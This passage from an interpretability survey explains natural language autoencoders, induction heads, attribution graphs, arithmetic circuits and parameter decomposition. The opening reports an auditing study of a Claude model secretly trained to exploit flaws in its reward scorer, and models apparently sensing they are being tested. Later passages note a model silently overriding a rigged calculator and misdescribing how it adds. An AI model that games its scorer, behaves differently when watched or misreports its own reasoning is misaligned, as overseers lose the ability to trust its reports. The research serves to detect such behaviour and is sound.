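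The descriptions also mentioned being tested when the model's own text did not. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports this on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in under 1% of real conversations. The researchers counted a transcript if any one of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test, so the figures are useful for comparison but don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. The rate fell, as expected, when they made the test prompts more realistic.

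In another experiment, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA identified this motive 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data, and agents without one did so less than 3% of the time. SAEs did not reliably help. They had entries for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The comparison is not quite even, because the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, with the relevant knowledge already in its weights.

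The descriptions are often wrong in their details. One description, produced for a poem about a rabbit, quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the poem. Another, for a passage on Korean history, named a historical source that the passage doesn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than specifics, and so were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

Training allows false details because the loss rewards a description only for how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. A false detail barely affects the loss if the reconstructor ignores it. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to check any single claim. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction improved. The verbalizer is also a complete language model, so it can guess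 a plausible king or book from a faint trace of "Korean history", and it learned to describe thoughts from another model's guesses in the rehearsal. Readers can catch an invented quotation by checking the text, but they have no similar way to check a claim about what the model intends.

Interventions give partial support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit" and changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout. They then reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to the model. The model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, but the edit worked only about half the time and some verses were garbled.

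An NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes up to 500 tokens about every activation it reads. A more basic limit is that researchers can't use its descriptions to calculate how one representation affects another. For example, when Opus 4.6 used a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492, it reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. To test this, the researchers measured the effects of dictionary features on one another. A feature for "ends in 91", active while the model was reading the question, outweighed one for "ends in 92", active on the calculator's output. The researchers could calculate these effects because each feature has a direction and a strength, which an English description lacks.

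## How features are linked into circuits

Once features have directions and strengths, researchers can calculate how some of them lead to others. The best-understood circuit in language models consists of two attention heads and is small enough to work through by hand, without a dictionary of features.

### The induction head

Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and, some sentences later, reaches the word "Aunt" again. "Sally" is a good guess for the next word, even if this aunt never appeared in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) writes the rule behind this guess as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The rule is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

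A single head in the first layer can't follow this rule. At the second "Aunt", its query could match the first "Aunt", but the token to copy is "Sally", one position later, and the key at "Sally" contains nothing about the word before it. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information before a later head can use it.

The earlier head's queries and keys match neighbouring positions, so the head moves information to each position almost entirely from the one before it. The value carries the preceding token's identity, which the head adds to the residual stream along different directions from those that hold the current token's identity. The vector at "Sally" then represents both "Sally" and "preceded by Aunt".

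The later head is the induction head. It computes its query from the current token, its keys from the marks that the earlier head left, and its values from each token's own identity. For example, in the text "Aunt Sally waved. Aunt", ignoring the full stop, we can represent "Aunt", "Sally" and "waved" as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the query weights multiply a word's vector by 5, the query at the last "Aunt" is (5, 0, 0).

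| Position | Key (preceding token) | Dot product with query | Share of attention | Value (own token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.007 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Sally | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.980 | (0, 1, 0) |
| waved | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.007 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Aunt | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.007 | (1, 0, 0) |

The weighted sum of the values is about (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), which the output matrix turns into a high logit for "Sally". The circuit does not depend on which words appear, so it also works on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where a memorised table of word pairs would be useless. Olsson and colleagues therefore use such sequences to define an induction head as one that attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the logit of the token it attends to.

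They also proposed, more broadly, that looser versions of this circuit, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most *in-context learning*, the improvement in a model's predictions as a text gets longer. They studied 34 transformers and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. The evidence is causal for small models, but for large ones it is mainly that the heads and the ability appear together during training.

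*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Setting every induction head to zero left the two smaller models no better than chance at predicting artificial token sequences, and made the largest much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. But predicting ordinary text doesn't depend on literal copying alone. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found a separate set of heads that copy whole words and also help translate them. Without the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

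### Replacing the MLP layers

The two heads communicate only through the residual stream, so a few matrix multiplications show how they interact. Most circuits in a large model also pass through MLP layers, where the effect of one feature on another depends on everything else that is active. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for dealing with this dependence.

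An SAE describes the activations at one place but not how an MLP layer turns one set of activations into the next. A transcoder learns that calculation, again using only a few active features. Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

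ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the strengths of the features that read from that layer, and ŷ_ℓ approximates the layer's MLP output. JumpReLU sets readings below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training reduces the squared error over all layers plus a penalty that levels off as a feature gets stronger. This penalty is therefore closer to a count of active features than the penalty in an ordinary SAE, which is the sum of feature strengths.

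Circuits are shorter when each feature can write to several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced them with features in the first layer. In the same comparison, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Shorter circuits are easier to read but can hide real steps. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer, and if the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph leaves it out.

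With the MLP layers replaced, the network becomes a *replacement model*. The largest one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on all text is probably higher. The replacement model is still too inaccurate to stand in for the original, because small errors in early layers grow in later ones.

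### From replacement model to attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the transcoder's error at every layer and token position, and add each error back into the calculation as a fixed term. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much weight each head gives to each position) and the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream.

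Freezing makes the connections between features linear. If a head at "in" gives "Tower" a fixed share of 0.9, doubling a feature at "Tower" doubles what the head carries over from it. The contribution of a source feature s to a later feature t is then

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the strength of the source and w_{s→t} adds up all the direct routes between the two, through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The contributions to a feature add up exactly to its reading before the threshold. For instance, a feature that makes the model output "Austin" might receive these contributions:

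| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Say a capital | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Dallas | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Error terms | – | – | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

An *attribution graph* shows the input tokens, active features, error terms and likely outputs as nodes, joined by these contributions. Even a short prompt can give millions of connections, so the next step is to remove the unimportant ones. The algorithm ignores the signs of the contributions and scales those entering each node to add up to 1. It then multiplies the shares along every path to the output. In the example, Texas supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" supplies half the input to the output, that path counts for 0.3. A direct connection from Texas worth 0.1 would raise its influence to 0.4. If A is the table of shares, the sum over paths of every length is

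B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This leaves roughly one node in ten and one connection in 500. Hundreds of nodes may still remain, so the researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes" such as "Texas".

For the given prompt, the local model's activations and logits match the original model's exactly, but the error terms would guarantee this even for a transcoder with no features, since the entire output of every MLP layer would then count as error. The claim that the original model gets its answer through the same steps is approximate, so researchers test it by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph. They usually keep attention frozen in these tests too, so a feature's direct effect on the next one is almost certain to agree with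 the graph. The informative results are the effects further along the chain, especially changes in the model's answer.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised this answer or worked out the state first.

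The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". Dallas also connected directly to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

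They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Like the swap from spider to ant in the J-lens experiments, this shows that the answer can depend on an unstated intermediate concept. The graph also shows where the concept came from and what it combined with, but it shows the step from Dallas to Texas only as a learned connection. Some replacement features from outside the United States also had to be made much stronger to change the answer.

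### A rhyme chosen in advance

Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although the model produces one token at a time, features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Injecting a feature for "green" also changed the ending, but only when it was injected at the line break. In 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases and usually wrote a sensible line leading up to it. For instance, a couplet about moonlight that had ended in "night" now ended "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

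The planned word also affected the words before it. In the original couplet, "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

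Arithmetic lets researchers check a feature on every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, the graph divided into two main routes. One worked with rough sizes, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "the sum is about 92". The other handled the last digits, combining a 6 and a 9 into "the sum ends in 5". The model needs both routes to get the answer. If the rough estimate covers 88 to 97, the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

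The features that combine particular digits work like entries in an addition table. Their existence follows partly from the mathematics. A transcoder feature adds up contributions from its inputs, so its reading for a + b has the form g(a) + h(b), with the threshold included. Suppose one feature detected every sum equal to 5. Its readings for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would both be positive, and

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

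At least one bracket on the right must then be positive, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The feature therefore can't detect the sum in a single step, but it can detect one particular pair of digits, and a later feature can combine the pairs with the same sum.

Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the rough estimate mostly intact. The answer changed to 98, as though the last digits were 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 and 6 would give. These results confirm that the routes are separate, but they don't support a simple rule for what replaces a suppressed digit.

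The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in texts with no explicit sum. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year, 1995. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is better evidence of a reusable calculation than the original sum, since the numbers come from quite different sources. However, when asked how it added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the 1, as in the method taught at school.

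### Rotations or many partial rules

There are two main accounts of how language models do arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues proposed a "bag of heuristics", in which each of many neurons recognises a pattern, such as a range or a last digit, and makes the answers that fit it more likely. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers as a helix and proposed a "Clock" algorithm that adds numbers by rotating them around circles. On a circle with a period of 10, each unit is 36°. The digits 6 and 9 lie at 216° and 324°, which add up to 540°. Subtracting a full turn gives 180°, the position of 5, which is the last digit of 15.

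Ameisen and colleagues' graph has features like those in the bag of heuristics, but it also shows how they build on one another. The rotation account fits some of the same activity, since a feature for sums that end in 5 can be described as a rule or as one position on a circle of period 10. The accounts differ over features such as "the number begins with 95", which has no simple period. Ameisen and colleagues found such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but acknowledged that some of their less important, roughly periodic features might only reflect the model's periodic representation of numbers.

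*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B solves problems such as "what month is six months after August?" The model calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February, although it represents months on a circle and could reach February by rotating August halfway round.

To locate the calculation, the researchers trained projections that pick out at most 16 dimensions of the residual stream carrying one quantity, such as the starting month. They then copied only those dimensions from one prompt into another. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December. Swapping the starting month at the last token worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after the MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower,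 while swapping the result worked nearly every time. The pattern was similar for days of the week and hours.

The researchers also patched results between different kinds of problem. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February. In the other direction, copying the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made it answer 14. Patches from months into sums gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and never produced a month. Results of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but they gave different numbers when patched into a sum, so the model had not yet converted them to months.

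Patching showed that Llama had still calculated the correct sum for some questions it got wrong, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". This was true in 63% of the interventions on wrongly answered month questions, which suggests that those errors arose in the conversion. *The Shape of Addition* similarly finds that a model that gives a wrong answer may still contain correct parts of the calculation. It attributes errors of one unit to noise that pushes an internal value for the carry across the threshold between two whole numbers.

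### Twenty-eight neurons and several circles

The sum itself lies on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same study, gives the example of 17, which is at position 1 on the period-2 circle, 2 on the period-5 circle, 7 on the period-10 circle, and 17 on the period-100 circle. The period-100 circle alone could distinguish all these numbers, but 17 and 18 are only 3.6° apart on it, whereas they are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle.

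Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP layer, that write to these circles. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on pairs of large numbers. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and the vectors that each group adds to the residual stream combine to point at the right place on its circle. For example, two neurons distinguish odd from even, and removing them shifted the model's predictions towards neighbouring answers.

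The gated neurons described earlier may be well suited to this, because they multiply two readings. For questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number through the gate and the other through the second direction. Adding two angles requires products of this kind:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Multiplication also avoids the obstacle in the transcoder calculation. For whole numbers, (a + b − 4) × (6 − a − b) is positive only when a + b = 5, and one gated neuron could approximate this product. An addition table may therefore be a necessary step for a transcoder but not for every model it imitates.

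This is strong evidence for a shared adding mechanism in one model, though Goodfire calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete". The researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to steer the answer by moving the sum around them. The study also did not examine how Llama converts 14 into February, or whether it uses the same mechanism to count backwards.

### How much the graphs explain

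Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs cover only a small part of what the model does. The transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of 11.5% and agreed with the original model on only half of the test prompts. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a higher reconstruction error, 21.7%.

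Error terms have no incoming connections, so any path traced back to one ends there. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens, compared with 37% when each layer had a separate transcoder. Tracing is much less successful on unusual text. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request.

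Frozen attention is an equally serious problem. For a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and ends in "Aunt", the attribution graph shows only that an earlier "Sally" led to the answer "Sally". It omits the whole induction mechanism, which determines where the head attends, because the method takes attention as given. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 but does not show how the model chose that option. Ameisen and colleagues called finding a way to trace attention one of the most important directions for future work.

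Each graph also describes a single prompt. In principle, the transcoder's weights connect features in the same way on every prompt, but many of these connections are interference weights that have no effect on real text. Weighting the connections by how often features are active together removes many of the interference weights, but it can also remove real connections. For example, if one feature reliably prevents another from becoming active, the two never appear together, so the connection between them is removed. The researchers had more success with addition, where they could restrict the analysis to features that were active on sums.

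Even similar prompts can activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active in all of them. Grouping features by hand avoids this problem for one prompt, but makes it harder to tell whether another prompt uses the same circuit.

They also measured how well the graphs predict interventions. Across 20 prompts, the influence a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they changed a feature in both the original model and the local replacement, the resulting changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences between the two models grew substantially over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains than for long ones.

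### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

The error terms and the training costs both come from the transcoder. Arora and colleagues avoid them by tracing circuits through the model's own MLP neurons. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". The score m is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. They measure *faithfulness* by replacing every neuron outside the circuit with its average activation:

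faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_none is the score with all neurons replaced. If the intact model scores 5, the model with all neurons replaced scores 1, and the circuit alone scores 4.8, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. The researchers also replace the circuit and keep everything else. If the circuit includes all the important neurons, the score should then fall to about m_none.

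About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs for two reasons. First, they measured the output of the MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the earlier work used a noisier method to estimate each neuron's importance. Arora and colleagues instead treat the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed for each input, much as Ameisen and colleagues do, and multiply a neuron's activation by its effect on the score in this simplified model. They then test the selected circuit in the original model.

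They also repeated the Dallas example in Llama. Their method found 257 important neurons, from which they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups that matched the ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They already knew which groups to look for, so the interventions are better evidence than this match. Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" led it to name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

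These results undermine one argument for transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoders much better than neurons, but in their comparison they only removed neuron activations below a threshold. Arora and colleagues point out that they never ran the full tracing method on neurons. A researcher can now trace a circuit without training a second network or leaving part of the MLP calculation in error terms. But the attribution still treats attention patterns as fixed, so it does not explain why a head attends where it does.

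The connections are also far less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the thousand most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness on subject–verb agreement. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group neurons and automatically describe the groups.

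## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Neurons, dictionary entries and transcoder features all describe a network through its activations, but the weights determine what the network computes. A transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a much wider one that has a different nonlinear function, rather than decomposing the original layer's weights. The replacement can match the original on every text anyone has tried and still be wrong on new ones, just as x² and |x| are equal at −1, 0 and 1 but differ at 2.

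A substitute can also produce the right outputs through the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied a toy model whose logical steps were known, and found that a cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a chain of steps as a sum of single steps while still matching the model's behaviour. The shorter Copenhagen circuit in the previous section may have this problem.

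In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore split up the weights themselves, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. Any sum of the resulting pieces is a set of weights for a network with the same layers and nonlinear functions as the original.

### One matrix as a sum of simple pieces

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

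Each term is a *rank-one* matrix, the simplest kind there is. It reads one number from the input, the dot product with v, and writes that multiple of u to the output. Many different sums give the same matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (3, −1) splits by columns or by rows:

| | Split by columns | Split by rows |
|---|---|---|
| First piece | reads the first coordinate, writes along (1, 3) | reads the sum of the coordinates, writes along (1, 0) |
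| Second piece | reads the second coordinate, writes along (1, −1) | reads three times the first minus the second, writes along (0, 1) |
| Output for (2, 1) | (2, 6) + (1, −1) = (3, 5) | (3, 0) + (0, 5) = (3, 5) |
| Output for (2, 0) | (2, 6) + (0, 0) = (2, 6) | (2, 0) + (0, 6) = (2, 6) |

Suppose only one coordinate of the input is active at a time. The split by columns then needs only one piece for each input, while the split by rows needs both pieces. VPD looks for the split that needs the fewest pieces per input on real text, so the data determine where to cut the matrix. The split may have more pieces in total than the matrix has rows or columns, as superposition would require.

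VPD builds on two earlier methods. In attribution-based parameter decomposition, every component was as large as the whole network, so the method needed too much memory for anything but toy models. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many components each input would use, and the method estimated each component's importance from gradients, which often poorly predict the effect of removing it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the rank-one pieces and replaced the gradient estimates with random removals. The paper recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models but did not test the method on a language model.

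### Removable in any combination

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* points out that a model that has stored the capital of France shouldn't need that fact for a sentence about the colour of the sky. Removing the corresponding part of the weights should leave the prediction for that sentence unchanged. VPD trains a second network, the *causal importance function*, to predict which pieces of the weights can be removed. It uses the model's activations to give every piece a score g between 0 and 1 at every token. Training then multiplies each piece by a number m, its mask, which can lie anywhere between g and 1. A piece with a score of 1 therefore has to stay fully on, while one with a score of 0 can be on, off or anything in between, and the output should stay the same in every case.

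Switching off all the low-scoring pieces at once and checking the output would be easier, but that test can mislead. If piece A adds 1 to the logit of "Paris" and piece B subtracts 1, switching off both leaves the logit unchanged, even though each piece affects it.

| Pieces left on | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0 |
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | +1 |
| B only | −1 |

Removing both together changes nothing, so both would count as unnecessary under the easy test. But both have an effect, because the logit changes when either one is removed alone. VPD has to give them high scores because it requires the output to be preserved under every combination of masks.

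There are too many combinations to check, so VPD samples them in two ways. It uses random masks, which take little compute but rarely find the worst case. With 100 cancelling pairs like A and B, independent random masks would typically shift the logit by about 4, because most of the changes offset one another, while turning every A on and every B off would shift it by 100. VPD therefore also runs an adversarial search, which changes the masks step by step in the direction that damages the output most.

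The full training loss adds up five terms, each with its own weighting:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | changes in the output under masks chosen to do damage |
| Stochastic reconstruction | changes in the output under random masks |
| Importance minimality | high importance scores, added up over all pieces and tokens |
| Frequency minimality | pieces that are important on many tokens |
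| Remainder size | any part of the original weights that the pieces leave out |

The first two terms measure the change in output with the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the original and masked models give to each possible next token. It is zero when the two models agree. Without the third term, the importance function could avoid error by giving every piece a score of 1.

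The fourth term, frequency minimality, discourages merging unrelated mechanisms into one rank-one piece. Two mechanisms that write along the same direction add up to a single rank-one matrix, because uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ. If each mechanism matters on three tokens, with no overlap, the merged piece has a score of 1 on six tokens, and the importance minimality penalty is 6 whether or not they are merged. Frequency minimality multiplies each piece's total by log₂(1 + total). The penalty is then 6 × log₂ 7, or about 16.8, for the merged piece and 2 × 3 × log₂ 4 = 12 for the two separate pieces, which pushes training toward separating them.

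The fifth term keeps the remainder small. The remainder is a matrix that holds whatever the pieces miss, so that the pieces and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights. VPD treats the remainder as unnecessary on every input.

### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on ordinary text, then used VPD to decompose its 24 attention and MLP matrices, leaving out the embedding. Of the 38,912 pieces available, 9,972 ended up in use, and about 205 were important at a typical token.

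They then measured the model's loss with different subsets of the pieces switched on. The last column gives pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of the original training run the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Version | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
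| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With every piece on, the decomposition loses almost nothing. The fourth row is closer to what we would use in an explanation, because it keeps only the pieces that the importance function selects. In that row, the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about a fifth. Random masks do better mainly because, on average, they leave the supposedly unnecessary pieces half on, which suggests that those pieces still contribute something.

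The GPT-4 autoencoder described earlier recovered 10% of pretraining compute while replacing one layer, and VPD recovers 8–27% while replacing the attention and MLP weights of a whole model. These figures are hard to compare because the models differ enormously in size and the measure also depends on how efficiently each was trained. Comparing VPD with transcoders on the same small model is fairer. When the researchers replaced all four MLP layers, VPD did less damage than transcoders for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. However, VPD had been trained to preserve the final output, and the transcoders only to imitate each layer. When both methods had the same objective, VPD no longer led consistently, although it still did better than transcoders when the test differed from the training objective.

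VPD's pieces were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features. In the test, a judge model saw several passages where a piece was important and one where it wasn't, and had to pick the odd one out. The pieces did well only after the researchers ignored importance scores below 0.1. Some pieces seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether their reading was strongly positive or strongly negative, like the two poles of a gated neuron.

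The clearest advantage is less feature splitting. The researchers trained decompositions with half, one, two and four times the original number of available pieces, and each used roughly 6,500–7,000 of them (counted slightly differently from the figure above). With transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

The rule about combinations explains the difference. If VPD replaced one component for France with ten near-copies, one for each of ten cities, each copy would have to be strong enough to write "France" alone. In a text about Paris, VPD would mark only the Paris copy as important. But the rule allows the other nine to be on as well, and together the copies could write "France" up to ten times too strongly. The same rule excludes a more extreme case, in which a decomposition works as a lookup table with a separate component for every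 training text. Such a table would reproduce every output perfectly if the unneeded components were all off, and it could be built without looking inside the network.

### Attention that spans several heads

Attribution graphs based on transcoders take the attention pattern as given. VPD treats the attention matrices like any others, so it can help explain why a head attends where it does. Apart from scaling, a head's attention score between tokens t and s is an exact sum over pairs of query and key pieces:

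score = Σ (v_q · x_t)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

Here x_t and x_s are the residual streams at the two tokens. The first factor is what the query piece reads from x_t, the last is what the key piece reads from x_s, and the middle factor measures how well the two pieces match within that head. The model rotates queries and keys according to their positions in the text, so the middle factor changes with the distance between the tokens.

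In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece match best when the tokens are close together. Both are important on more than 96% of tokens. The pair acts in several heads at once, although researchers would usually look for a single "previous-token head", like the first head of the induction circuit, and this layer has an obvious candidate. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing other query pieces made hardly any difference. The heads seem to carry different information forward, which may be why the model uses more than one.

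The same query piece also works with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks, which draws attention back to the last boundary in the text. Another pair links forms of "to be" with an earlier "it", as in "it is unusual", but sometimes links the verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Six pieces or 150

For the text "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the circuit, the researchers searched for the fewest pieces that preserve this one prediction. When they simply switched everything else off, six pieces were enough. Four carry something like femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer, and two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The six also give the right answer for "The lady lost".

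The six pieces gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the original model's 0.586, so they don't accurately reproduce what the model does. Under adversarial masks, the probability fell below 0.0005. A full explanation must also include the effects of the missing pieces, some of which support other continuations.

When the search required the circuit to withstand adversarial masks, it kept 150 pieces. This larger circuit still contained the two routes, and removing one piece from the first route changed the original model's top answer to "his". The circuit still fell to 0.443 under adversarial masks, so it is incomplete too, and the researchers did not try to interpret all of it. They also note that their graphs show how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them.

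### Editing the model by hand

If a piece is a working part of the model, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that matters when the model processes the eyes of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not when it processes other colons. They kept the direction the piece reads and replaced the direction it writes with the direction that raises the logit of "o". The model then completed emoticons as surprised faces.

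They compared this edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit at the same success rate. With 10 examples, LoRA disturbed the nearby text less than the manual edit did, but it had a larger effect on text in general. The manual edit required no further training, though the researchers had chosen emoticons because the model has a few pieces devoted to them.

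A later experiment used the same decomposition to remove the model's German by adjusting one number, the strength of a piece whose label mentioned only German. About four German tokens of training data were enough to reduce the model to guessing on German text with little harm to English, whereas LoRA needed 32. The training protected only English, but French and Spanish were also almost unaffected, whereas LoRA usually damaged them. The change did harm Italian, apparently because the piece was not purely German. The four-token figure also understates the German data used, since the decomposition and its labels had already drawn on much more German text.

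### A longer search for damage

VPD's central claim is that the unneeded pieces can go in any combination. To test it, Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversarial search run for longer and measured the KL divergence from the original model:

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67, so by 320 steps the output is mostly destroyed. The search did this even though it could change only pieces that the importance function had marked as at least partly unnecessary, and had to use the same setting for each piece across a whole batch of texts. On this evidence, the claim holds only against a weak search.

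The researchers agree that the decomposition should be more robust, but they don't think perfect robustness is the right goal. Under superposition, inactive circuits leave small amounts of noise in the activations. A powerful enough search can combine enough of this noise to change the output, even if the decomposition is ideal. They suggest aiming for robustness to the removals people are likely to make in practice, but they don't know how much robustness that requires.

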